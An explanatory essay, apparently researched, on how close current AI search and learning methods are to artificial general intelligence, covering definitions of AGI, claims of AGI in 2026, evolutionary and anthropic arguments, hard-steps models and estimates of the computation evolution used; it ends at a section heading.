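# How Near Artificial General Intelligence Is to Current Search and Learning Methods

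## What the question asks, and the methods it concerns

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans can. Nobody has a design for one. The strongest AI systems of the past decade came out of automated search, in which engineers specify a space of possible systems and a way of scoring them, and a computer searches for one that scores well. Natural selection, a comparable process with no engineer or goal, produced the human brain. How near AGI is therefore depends partly on how hard general intelligence is to find and how good current methods are at finding it.

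Every such search has a *search space*, the set of all candidates the method could in principle produce. This might be every program below a certain length, or every setting of a neural network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. It also has an *evaluator*, the procedure that scores a candidate (called a "fitness function" in work on evolution). Generating and scoring candidates takes computation.

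### How each method finds something

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, perhaps a few hundred. It scores them all, discards the worst, copies the best with small random changes, often combines parts of two good candidates, and repeats the cycle for many generations. Anything that yields a number can serve as the evaluator, such as a test of how far a simulated robot walks or how fast a program runs, so the method is very widely applicable. It is also wasteful, because a score does not show which part of the candidate to change, and most random changes make the candidate worse.

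Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, gets far more information from each evaluation. Here the candidate is a single network and the evaluator is a formula for its error. For a language model, a neural network trained to predict text, the error is large when the network gave a low probability to the word that came next. The computer uses calculus to find the slope of the error with respect to every parameter, then changes each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the list of parameters, L the error, ∇L the list of slopes and η the size of the step. Computing all the slopes takes roughly twice as much computation as computing the error. A network with a billion parameters therefore gets a billion slopes for the computation of about three evaluations, while an algorithm that changed one parameter at a time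 would need a billion evaluations. The method only works if the error is smooth enough to have slopes, which a yes-or-no result, such as whether a program ran, is not.

Reinforcement learning works with evaluators like that one. The system acts, for instance by writing out an attempt at a maths problem, and then receives a reward. Training makes the actions that preceded a high reward more probable. Present-day systems still make this adjustment by gradient descent, but the slopes used are those of the system's own action probabilities, so the reward can come from a black box. However, a single number at the end of a long attempt gives little information. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts can learn from that success, but one that never solves it has nothing to learn from unless something rewards near misses.

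Tree search looks for an answer without changing the system itself. It starts from the present state and considers the possible next steps, then the steps that could follow each of those, and so on. The number of branches grows fast. A formal proof with twenty plausible moves at every line has about 10¹³ versions by the tenth line. Practical programs therefore concentrate on the branches that an estimate, now often from a trained network, rates as promising. When a finished model uses computation to explore and check possible answers in this way, researchers call it *test-time search*.

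In language-model-guided evolution, a language model replaces random mutation. The model receives the best programs so far and writes altered versions. A computer runs and scores these, and the high scorers go into the model's prompt for the next round. Random edits usually break a program, but a model trained on a lot of code usually writes edits that run, and a fair number of them are sensible. The model can still be wrong about whether an edit helps, so a separate program does the scoring.

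### Why partial success matters

Suppose the search space is all strings of 100 bits (ones and zeros). There are 2¹⁰⁰ such strings, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and exactly one is correct. If the evaluator returns only "right" or "wrong", no method beats guessing, which takes about 2¹⁰⁰ tries. At a billion tries a second, that is about 40 trillion years.

Now let the evaluator return the number of correct bits. Start from a random string, which will have about 50 bits wrong, flip one bit at random, and keep the change if the score goes up. When k bits are wrong, a random flip hits one of them with probability k/100, so the next improvement takes 100/k tries on average. The expected total is

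100 × (1/50 + 1/49 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 450.

The first 25 corrections take about 70 of those tries, and the last one takes 100. If the evaluator returned the positions of the wrong bits, which is roughly the kind of information gradient descent uses, all of them could be corrected in one try.

The search space is the same size throughout. The only difference is how much the evaluator reveals about a partly correct candidate. In an intermediate case, the score rises only when a complete block of ten bits is correct, and a search that works on one block at a time needs about 1,000 guesses per block, or 10,000 in all. With two blocks of fifty bits, it needs about 2 × 10¹⁵. The number of guesses depends mainly on the longest stretch without any reward, and so does the benefit of extra computation. Ten times as many tries would let the bit-by-bit method handle a string of roughly 700 bits, but with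 the all-or-nothing evaluator they would add only about three bits to the original hundred.

The example makes search look more capable than it is in one respect, because whoever writes the evaluator must already know the string, and nobody has an evaluator for general intelligence. Engineers use stand-ins such as predicting text, winning games or passing exams, but these can reward steps that don't lead to general intelligence. Much of the disagreement about AGI is over whether a path of steps rewarded by these stand-ins leads there.

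### What "near" can mean

One possibility is that existing methods would reach AGI if they had more computation. This gap can at least be measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow AGI, estimates that the computation a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year and investment in hardware about 2.5-fold. Together these have let the computation used in the largest training runs grow about fourfold a year. At that pace a gap of three orders of magnitude would close in five years, and most people would call it small. A gap of twelve would take twenty years, and annual spending would have to grow some 90-million-fold, which no economy could pay for. Genewein and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows how ability will rise with computation. If each equal step in ability takes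 a multiple of the computation needed for the step before, progress could be slow even if all these trends continue.

AGI might also be near in the sense that the current methods are right but need more work. That work includes better training data, tools, memory, practice on realistic tasks, and many small efficiency gains. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold a year, so reaching a fixed level of performance takes about a third of the computation it took a year earlier. They credit this mostly to incremental changes. Multiplying this gain by the growth in hardware and spending gives the growth in *effective compute*, which they round to tenfold a year. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, has long spoken as if the remaining gap were of this kind. Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, quotes him on how far text models can go: "it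 is going to go to AGI." If he is right, the gap could be small, with a few faults that are already shrinking from model to model, or large, with many stubborn faults that each need years of work but no discovery.

The missing piece may instead be an idea that nobody has had yet. The gap would be small if it were a single idea, which one research group might find next year and which could be used on existing hardware at once, and large if it were several ideas, some of which couldn't be seen until the earlier ones were in place. Trend lines can't measure this distance. As with the long unrewarded block in the bit string, more computation would hardly help unless AI systems became able to search for the ideas as well.

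Today's models learn little that lasts from their users, and people classify this shortcoming differently. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told Big Technology that ideally a model would itself change over time, and that this technique "has not been cracked yet". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that whether a model's memory sits in its parameters or in notes it writes is a detail, and that note-taking had gone "unreasonably far". Hassabis is describing a missing idea and Brockman an engineering choice, and an outsider could extrapolate from current progress only if Brockman's reading is right.

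### What would count as AGI

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" in the early 2000s to collaborators who wanted a name for systems that could take on many kinds of problems, unlike the single-task programs of the day. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, traces an earlier use to a 1997 conference paper by Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student.

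If AGI only has to be more general than narrow programs, it may already exist. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI had arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Agüera y Arcas treats generality and ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading. Today's machines don't meet that standard, no matter how much they can do.

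OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To meet this definition, a system must be broadly capable and must work without a person directing every action. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* treats these as separate requirements. The system need not be good at anything that nobody pays for. OpenAI has also used other definitions. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase "generally smarter than humans", which does not mention work. Its 2023 contract with Microsoft defined AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits, according to reporting by The Information that Kahn cites.

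Hassabis sets a higher bar, describing AGI to Big Technology as a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all". In an older interview, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, he also asked for robust behaviour across all cognitive tasks, so a system with one lasting weakness would not qualify.

Several groups have tried to make such definitions measurable. Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in March 2026 to test ten faculties, including perception, memory, learning and social cognition, and to require at least median human performance in each, compared with adults who have at least a secondary education. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Yoshua Bengio and others use the "well-educated adult" as their standard. The AI critic Gary Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage in effect use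 the same standard in their ten-item list, which Roytburg (2026) describes in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. The list includes mastering a new video game within hours and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Very few well-educated adults could write such a screenplay, and it is easy in this area to slip from comparing AI with the typical person to comparing it with the best person in each field.

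Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, objects to the term "artificial general intelligence". He argues that human intelligence is highly specialised and seems general to people only because they cannot conceive of the problems it can't handle. He prefers to ask about human-level AI. If he is right, generality is not a natural endpoint for AI, but the engineering question remains.

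The answer depends heavily on which of these definitions is used. A system that does most office work unsupervised but retains nothing from one week to the next would have met Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition years ago. It might meet the one in OpenAI's charter, if office work makes up enough of the economy's valuable work. It would fail Hassabis's definition, and its shortcomings in memory and learning would be enough to fail the DeepMind test. Applying the Microsoft clause would require looking at OpenAI's accounts. Kahn reports that the company took in $13 billion in revenue in 2025, burned through $8 billion in cash and did not expect to break even until 2030.

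### Two declarations in September 2026

OpenAI began releasing its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman told reporters that he would let readers decide whether it qualified as AGI, then added "I think we're there" (Washington Post, cited in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). He had once expected AGI to arrive in a single recognisable moment. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he now said it had come in bits and pieces, and that it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, reproduced in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). OpenAI's launch materials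 did not claim that AGI had arrived.

In the interview with Stratechery before the launch, Brockman was less specific about the date. He thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". He was predicting when people will agree to use the word, which they could do without settling on a definition.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter. "AGI has arrived," he wrote on X on 6 September, congratulating OpenAI on a model trained on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, but adds that this commercial interest does not make the claim false. Huang had said much the same in March, after the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI could start a technology company and grow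 it to a value of $1 billion. Huang answered that the time was now, noting that Fridman had not required the company to stay that valuable. Later in the same conversation, he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. Roytburg points out that Huang's September post did not include the $1 billion benchmark.

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, test or threshold for what he said in September, and then compares Astra with tests that researchers have proposed. Anyone who wants to check either statement has to choose their own standard, which is more or less what Brockman had invited his listeners to do.

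## The argument that evolution shows intelligence is not hard to find

Natural selection produced the human brain without foresight, by keeping the variants that left the most descendants. Several writers have concluded that engineers, who can plan ahead and choose what to select for, should be able to produce intelligence too. The roboticist Hans Moravec made this argument in 1976, using the example of birds, bats and insects, which had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aircraft. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote his conclusion that the examples of evolved intelligence "should give us great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order."

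In his 2010 paper *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises. The first is that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically, without miracles. The second is that if evolution can do that, then people can probably produce human-level AI before long. Hardly anyone in this debate disputes the first premise, so the argument depends on the second, which combines claims about how easy the job was for evolution, how engineers compare with evolution, and how soon they could succeed.

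### Two routes from evolution to engineering

Shulman and Bostrom pulled these claims apart. By human-level AI they mean systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Their "argument from problem difficulty" has four premises:

1. Human intelligence is a product of evolution.
2. If evolution managed this, the task was "non-hard" for a process of that kind.
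3. If the task was non-hard for evolution, building human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If building it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably manage it before too long.

Shulman and Bostrom accept premise 1 and are willing to grant premise 4, so the argument depends mainly on premises 2 and 3. Premise 3 compares human ingenuity with blind search, and they insist that support for it must come from outside biology, for instance from the record of AI research. Assuming too much about human ingenuity would also make the argument unnecessary, since anyone confident enough that researchers can solve even extremely difficult problems does not need evolution as evidence.

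Shulman's slides on the same question, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, list fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that were fairly easy for people but hard for evolution. Evolution has enormous populations and plenty of time, but it can explore only small changes that help immediately, whereas people have theory and foresight. Shulman therefore treats the difficulty of evolving a feature as an upper bound on the difficulty of engineering it, and adds that engineering's speed-up over evolution may vary from problem to problem. The speed-up has been poor for some problems; for example, nobody has built a machine that feeds, repairs and copies itself as well as a bacterium does.

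The "argument from evolutionary algorithms" keeps premises 1 and 2 but relies on computing power instead of engineers' ingenuity. Its other premise is that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the relevant selection that occurred in nature. Engineers could then rerun the search and expect similar results. Shulman and Bostrom doubted the premise about computing speed because they roughly estimated that repeating evolution's selection would need more computation than another century of hardware progress could provide, unless engineers could make the search vastly more efficient.

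Both arguments need premise 2. In the bit-string example, the number of tries depended mainly on the longest stretch without any reward, and premise 2 amounts to the claim that evolution never had to cross a very long stretch of this kind on the way to human intelligence. If evolution did cross such a stretch by luck, engineers might face the same one. Rerunning evolution on one simulated planet would then probably fail, and they would have to simulate a great many planets to get one success.

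### Why one success is weak evidence

Shulman and Bostrom use two invented scenarios to test the inference from premise 1 to premise 2, that intelligence can't have been very hard to evolve because evolution produced it. In "Non-hard Intelligence", a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In "Hard Intelligence", workable designs are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces human-level intelligence.

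People on Earth would see the same thing in either scenario. However rare success is, everyone who wonders about it lives on a planet where it happened. This kind of sampling bias is called an *observation selection effect*. Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar. Observers could easily have found themselves on a planet without sonar, so the fact that bats have it suggests that evolving it probably isn't absurdly difficult. The same inference doesn't work for intelligence, because every planet with observers has it.

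How far the bias cancels the evidence is a matter of dispute, and the two leading answers are very far apart. One begins with the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), that observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class. The reference class is the group a person counts as "observers like me", which here can be all evolved intelligent beings. Suppose someone starts with even odds between the two scenarios. To update, they multiply the odds by the ratio of the probabilities that each scenario gives to the evidence:

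1 : 1 × (100% : 100%) = 1 : 1.

In both scenarios, every member of the reference class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so the fact that it evolved on Earth favors neither scenario. This calculation assumes a universe large enough to contain at least one such planet even if Intelligence is Hard. If the universe were no larger than the part we can observe, intelligence would almost certainly not evolve anywhere if Intelligence is Hard, so our existence would be strong evidence against that hypothesis.

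The rival approach adds the *self-indication assumption* (SIA). On this view, the fact that you exist is a reason, other things being equal, to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist. The procedure is to take the prior probability of each scenario, multiply it by the number of observers in a situation like one's own, and rescale. If there are N planets with life, Non-hard Intelligence gives roughly N civilisations and Hard Intelligence gives N/10¹⁰⁰⁰. Even odds become

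N : N/10¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰⁰ : 1

in favour of Non-hard Intelligence. Suppose biologists then found evidence making Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable as its rival. The odds would still be 10⁹⁷⁶ to 1 against it.

The answers differ because SSA compares proportions of observers and SIA compares numbers of observers. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. Before seeing a room number, a person who uses SSA gives heads and tails equal odds, while a person who uses SIA thinks tails is 100 times as likely, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Both then learn that they are in one of the first ten rooms. Everybody is in those rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people are if it landed tails, so the person who uses SSA now gives heads a probability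 of 100/101, and the person who uses SIA returns to even odds.

Shulman's slides include an everyday analogy that favours SIA. A radio show tosses a coin and phones one number from the directory if it lands heads, or a hundred if it lands tails. Someone who gets a call should suspect tails. The two camps disagree about whether existing is like getting a call, because a person who isn't called still exists to notice that.

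SIA also has awkward consequences. Anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a world with infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain of it after applying SIA. SIA also doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution. Humans appeared late on their planet and see no aliens, and observers in that position would be less common if evolving intelligence were very easy. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA leaves room for intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but rules out anything like 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. For a reader who accepts SIA, this makes premise 2 more or less secure. Most of the biology matters only to readers who are uneasy about settling a question about evolution without biological evidence.

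For them, SSA still allows some learning. Suppose it is equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% of planets with observers or on all of them. Observers don't need echolocation, so finding it on Earth moves the odds to 100 to 1 in favour of the theory that it exists on all of them. Evidence about intelligence must likewise be something that the existence of human observers did not guarantee.

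### Clever animals on separate branches

Humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago, a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large central nervous systems, good memories, visual communication and the use of tools. The line leading to crows split from the human line about 300 million years ago. Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split off about 100 million years ago, use tools and have some sense of number.

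Only one lineage had to become intelligent for humans to exist and observe evolution, so their existence did not depend on octopuses becoming clever too. Shulman and Bostrom therefore regard these cases of *convergent evolution*, in which separate lineages arrive at similar abilities, as evidence that getting from the first nervous systems to crow-like cognition is not exceedingly hard.

These cases count fully as separate evidence only if each lineage evolved intelligence independently. Biologists have long debated whether birds and mammals did, or whether both inherited complex neural circuits from a lizardlike ancestor that lived 320 million years ago. The ancestor's brain left no trace, so researchers compare the brains of living animals, both adult and developing. A series of studies published in *Science* in February 2025 favours separate origins, and Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence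 Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes them as the best evidence yet.

A sceptic can argue that the luck came earlier. All these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and Shulman and Bostrom note that nervous systems evolved only once, so their origin could have been arbitrarily improbable. The lucky step may also have been some obscure feature of early nerve cells that made brains easy to enlarge and improve later. Something similar happened with eyes, which evolved in many lineages with very different anatomies and are often cited by biologists as a model case of convergence. All eyes use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and share regulatory genes such as PAX6, which the common ancestor already had.

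If early neurons happened to have an unusually favourable design, that would matter more for AI than most kinds of evolutionary luck. Engineers may have to find that design or an equivalent, whereas they can ignore luck such as unusually favourable geology on Earth. Shulman and Bostrom point out that computer models of single neurons predict their behaviour impressively well. This is somewhat reassuring, although the models could still be missing a detail that matters.

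Crows are also far from human-level intelligence, and animal cognition may use methods that don't scale, just as chess programs beat every human at chess but can't be extended to other kinds of thinking. No other species has reached human level. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) recounts a debate in which the biologist Ernst Mayr stressed this point to the astronomer Carl Sagan. Mayr said that only one of some 50 billion species had become intelligent in the human sense. Sagan replied that if enough different paths lead to intelligence, the total probability can be high even when each path is very unlikely.

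A second species with human-level intelligence may be missing simply because the first species to develop technology takes over the niche and may wipe out its rivals. Whether modern humans did this to the Neanderthals is still debated, but if they did, two species recently had something like human intelligence, and the absence of a second one today doesn't show that such intelligence is hard to evolve. Shulman is left with several possibilities that convergence can't distinguish: human-level intelligence is fairly easy to evolve, or a hard step lies between crows or chimpanzees and people, or the ancestral worm had an exceptionally good brain plan.

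### What the dates can reveal

The physicist Brandon Carter drew a more pessimistic conclusion from how late humans appeared in Earth's habitable period. Evolution took more than four billion years to produce people, and in roughly another billion years the brightening Sun will make Earth uninhabitable for complex life. The Sun's lifetime depends on nuclear physics and the pace of evolution on biology, so Carter saw no reason for the two timescales to be similar. If the average time for intelligence to evolve were far shorter than the habitable period, humans should have appeared much earlier. An average about equal to the habitable period would be a coincidence. Carter therefore concluded that the average is far longer, in which case nearly all planets become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves, and on the few where it does evolve, it appears near the end of the habitable period.

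In Carter's model, this difficulty comes from a few *hard steps*, transitions that are necessary for intelligence and would each take longer on average than the whole habitable period. The steps must happen in order, and once one is complete, the next has a constant chance of happening each year. Carter treated everything else in evolution as easy.

If a hard step has an average waiting time of 1/λ, the probability that it happens around time t is proportional to λe^(−λt). When 1/λ is much longer than the habitable window T, this curve hardly falls between 0 and T. So on the rare planets where the step happens in time, it is about equally likely to happen at any moment in the window, whether the average wait is 100 billion years or 10¹⁰⁰ years.

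With n hard steps, the probability density for completing them at times x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ is close to λ₁λ₂…λₙ, which again does not depend on the times. The probability of finishing all of them within the window is close to λ₁λ₂…λₙTⁿ/n!. Dividing one by the other gives the density for successful planets alone:

n!/Tⁿ.

Every λ cancels, leaving the distribution of n points dropped at random into the window and then sorted. The points cut the window into n + 1 gaps, each T/(n + 1) long on average, and the time left over after the last step is one of these gaps. The points are evenly spaced only on average, since individual gaps vary a good deal.

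In *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) used this result to build tests of evolutionary timing. In his illustration, which Shulman and Bostrom quote, someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only about successes. In one success, the times were about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two short times probably belong to the two easy locks, but the other three times are similar. A lock that took a million years on average would also take 0.2 or 0.3 hours in a successful run.

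If about 1.1 billion years remain out of a window of 5.5 billion, then n + 1 is about 5, so Earth's record suggests roughly four hard steps. Carter originally allowed only one or two, because scientists then expected the biosphere to last several billion years more. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list later estimates of four and of five to six, and one analysis in which as many as twelve remained statistically acceptable. This spread is understandable because the chance of completing all n steps in the first 80% of the window, 0.8ⁿ, falls gradually as n grows. It is 41% for four steps, 21% for seven, 7% for twelve and about two in ten billion for a hundred.

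So evolution did not need hundreds of hard steps, and the model also implies that few of them were recent. If there were five hard steps and the last was human intelligence itself, the chance that another occurred in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines split is only about half of one per cent. This is encouraging for AI, because the candidates for early hard steps include the origin of life and of complex cells, which engineers do not have to repeat.

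However, the dates can't show how hard any step was, or even rule out an extremely improbable step at the end. Shulman and Bostrom also describe a dead end that the timing would not reveal. If nervous systems evolve easily, but most early designs can't scale up and the first to appear takes over all the niches, then intelligence would be rare. The few planets where it evolved would still have ordinary timelines. Engineers could also get stuck on a poor design, though they are better than evolution at starting again.

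*Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) extends Carter's model to include disasters that undo earlier progress. If disasters hit complex life harder than simple life, the hard steps on successful planets cluster towards the present. Some of the growth in complexity over the past 500 million years, when brains developed, might then consist of hard steps that earlier authors overlooked.

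### Rare luck or a slow planet

Earlier work had assumed that the steps were hard and asked how many there were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues fixed the list of steps and used the fossil dates to estimate the average wait for each. Their prior gave equal weight to every order of magnitude between roughly the time a fast-growing bacterium takes to divide and 10¹⁹ years. They corrected for the selection effect by dividing the likelihood of the dates by the probability that all the steps fit into Earth's habitable lifetime.

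One version has three steps: the origin of life, the origin of eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) and the origin of intelligence. Before accounting for the dates, it assigned a 27% probability to waiting times that would give a planet like Earth a better than 1% chance of producing intelligence. Accounting for the dates reduced that probability to 0.2% and put about 94% on waiting times that made the chance less than one in a trillion.

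These numbers depend heavily on the prior. The dates are evidence against short waits, since a step that typically takes a million years is unlikely to have taken two billion. But for the reason just derived, they fit a wait of 100 billion years and a wait of 10¹⁹ years about equally well. The probability of extreme rarity therefore depends mostly on the prior's upper limit. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this and calculate what would reverse their result. If each wait were capped at 40 billion years, the three-step model would give a 10% probability that the chance of intelligence exceeds 10%. They think a cap that low is unrealistic, given how little anyone knows about these transitions. Adopting SIA would also reverse their conclusion.

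*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, *Science Advances*, 2025) challenges Carter's premise that the timescale of evolution is unrelated to how long a planet stays habitable. It considers the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotic cells, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. These are on average 0.84 billion years apart, and the longest gaps are only two to three times the shortest. Mills and colleagues grant that this spacing looks like what Carter's model predicts, but they think another explanation also fits.

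Humans could not have survived on Earth for most of its history. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, they need air with at least 53–59% of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere did not reliably have that much until about 400 million years ago, 91% of the way through Earth's history. Eukaryotes and animals needed much less oxygen, but the air had hardly any until about 2.2 billion years ago. If each evolutionary step had to wait for suitable conditions, then humans appeared late because the conditions for them did, and no improbable event is needed to explain the timing.

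They also question whether a step that seems to have happened once was improbable. A first success can prevent a second, as when the earliest oxygen-producing bacteria crowded out any competitors that had not yet evolved the necessary biochemistry. Or several lineages may have succeeded and all but one died out. Biologists used to treat the origin of plastids, the structures in which plants and algae photosynthesise, as unique. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had acquired its own photosynthetic structures from a different lineage of bacteria, perhaps 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly never have recognised them as a second case.

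Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Oxygen can't explain the timing of the two earliest steps, for which they suggest other limits, such as sea temperature. It is also uncertain whether an atmosphere like Earth's was bound to fill with oxygen. If filling it took luck, the hard steps would be geological. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, another paper from 2025, lists the slow-environment view as an alternative but presents the hard-steps model as attractive, partly because it gives the simplest explanation of why nobody has seen aliens.

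Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried an oxygen delay in their own model, allowing the late steps to begin only once oxygen was high enough and vertebrates lived on land. Fast steps became more plausible, but the model still put over 60% of the probability on odds below one in a trillion. Most of that 60% again comes from the prior, so the result doesn't answer Mills and colleagues. The environmental account removes much of the reason to infer hard steps from the dates. It can't show that the steps were easy, and no set of dates from a single planet could. A second, independent origin of life would rule out very long waits for that step. Mills and colleagues hope for evidence from the atmospheres of distant planets. If their account is right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common among old Earth-like planets.

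Much of this dispute does not need to be settled to answer the question about AI. If the hard steps were the origins of life and of complex cells, intelligent life could be extremely rare even though evolving from worms to humans was fairly easy. A hard step near the end would be more troubling. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest one, the human ability to combine words into nested expressions, which might have depended on an unlikely combination of genetic changes that brought no advantage separately. Engineers may be able to avoid that step, since a language model trains on billions of sentences written by people who already have the ability.

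### Feasibility without a date

Human intelligence evolved through a physical process that selected among random variations. Intelligence is therefore physically possible, and at least one sequence of rewarded steps leads to it. Convergent evolution makes it unlikely that the part from simple nervous systems to clever animals was extremely hard, although a lucky common ancestor could weaken this evidence. Shulman and Bostrom call the overall support for premise 2 mixed and "perhaps moderate" on SSA; on SIA, the support is very strong. Someone who suspected that the whole evolution of intelligence was a 1-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ accident should therefore consider AI more feasible than before.

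Evolution produced intelligence by selecting organisms for how many descendants they left in a physical world. Engineers score their candidates on how well they predict text and solve problems. A route that natural selection rewards at every step may include long stretches that bring no reward under the engineers' measures, or there may be a shorter route that evolution could never have taken. The fossil record contains no evidence about which of these is true.

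The argument also does not establish when artificial general intelligence will arrive. In the argument from problem difficulty, the words "before too long" first appear in premise 4, which Shulman and Bostrom grant without arguing for it. The biological facts were the same in 1976, when Moravec expected success soon, as they were in 1876. Similarly, Leonardo da Vinci could watch birds and correctly conclude that flying machines were possible, but he could not infer when one would work. That took another four centuries, because it depended on light engines and a better understanding of wings and control. Only the argument from evolutionary algorithms includes a quantity that changes from year to year, the computing power that engineers can buy. Turning it into a date requires a figure for how much computation it would take to repeat evolution's search.

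## Estimates of the computation evolution used

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication that a computer performs on numbers such as 3.7 and 0.02. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Evolution did no arithmetic of this kind, so researchers estimate how many FLOP a computer would need to simulate whatever part of evolution mattered for intelligence. Their estimates differ enormously, mostly because they disagree about which part that was.

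### Counting the world's neurons

Shulman and Bostrom begin by excluding most of biological evolution from their estimate. Much of evolution may have gone into developing the chemistry that gives cells their energy, which engineers can skip because they have electricity. If the insights that matter for AI lie in nervous systems, the relevant history is less than a billion years long and involves far fewer organisms. The world contains about 10¹⁹ insects, compared with about 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria and other simple cells.

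In an evolutionary algorithm, the evaluator usually takes most of the computation. To score a simulated animal for intelligence, the computer has to simulate its brain as it develops, learns and acts, so the computation needed depends on the number of neurons. Shulman and Bostrom start with insects, which dominate animal life on land by weight, and give each one the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly. This is generous, because many small insects have only a few thousand. That gives 10²⁴ neurons, which they multiply by ten to include all other animals. Before farming, humans contributed less than a millionth of this total, because there were fewer than 10⁷ people with fewer than 10¹¹ neurons each.

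The cost of simulating one neuron depends on the detail. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million, and models that divide the cell into many compartments take 1,000 to 10,000 times more again. In the other direction, a model that treats groups of neurons as units might need only 1 to 10 FLOP/s per neuron. If c is the cost per neuron and the computer must get through a billion years of evolution in one year, it needs

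10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × c = 10³⁴ × c FLOP/s.

The simplest neuron model (c = 1) gives 10³⁴ FLOP/s, and the most detailed (c ≈ 10¹⁰) gives 10⁴⁴. Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The upper bound follows from their inputs, but the lower bound would require a neuron model that uses a thousandth of an operation per second, so 10³¹ looks like an error.

Shulman and Bostrom's comparison with real hardware also fits 10³⁴ FLOP/s better. The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers improved by an order of magnitude about every 6.7 years. A century at that pace adds fifteen orders of magnitude and reaches 10³¹, yet they write that a century would not be enough. Reaching 10³⁴ would take about 120 years, and 10⁴⁴ nearly 190. Over the one-year run, the corrected range is 3 × 10⁴¹ to 4 × 10⁵¹ FLOP.

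### Cotra's evolution anchor

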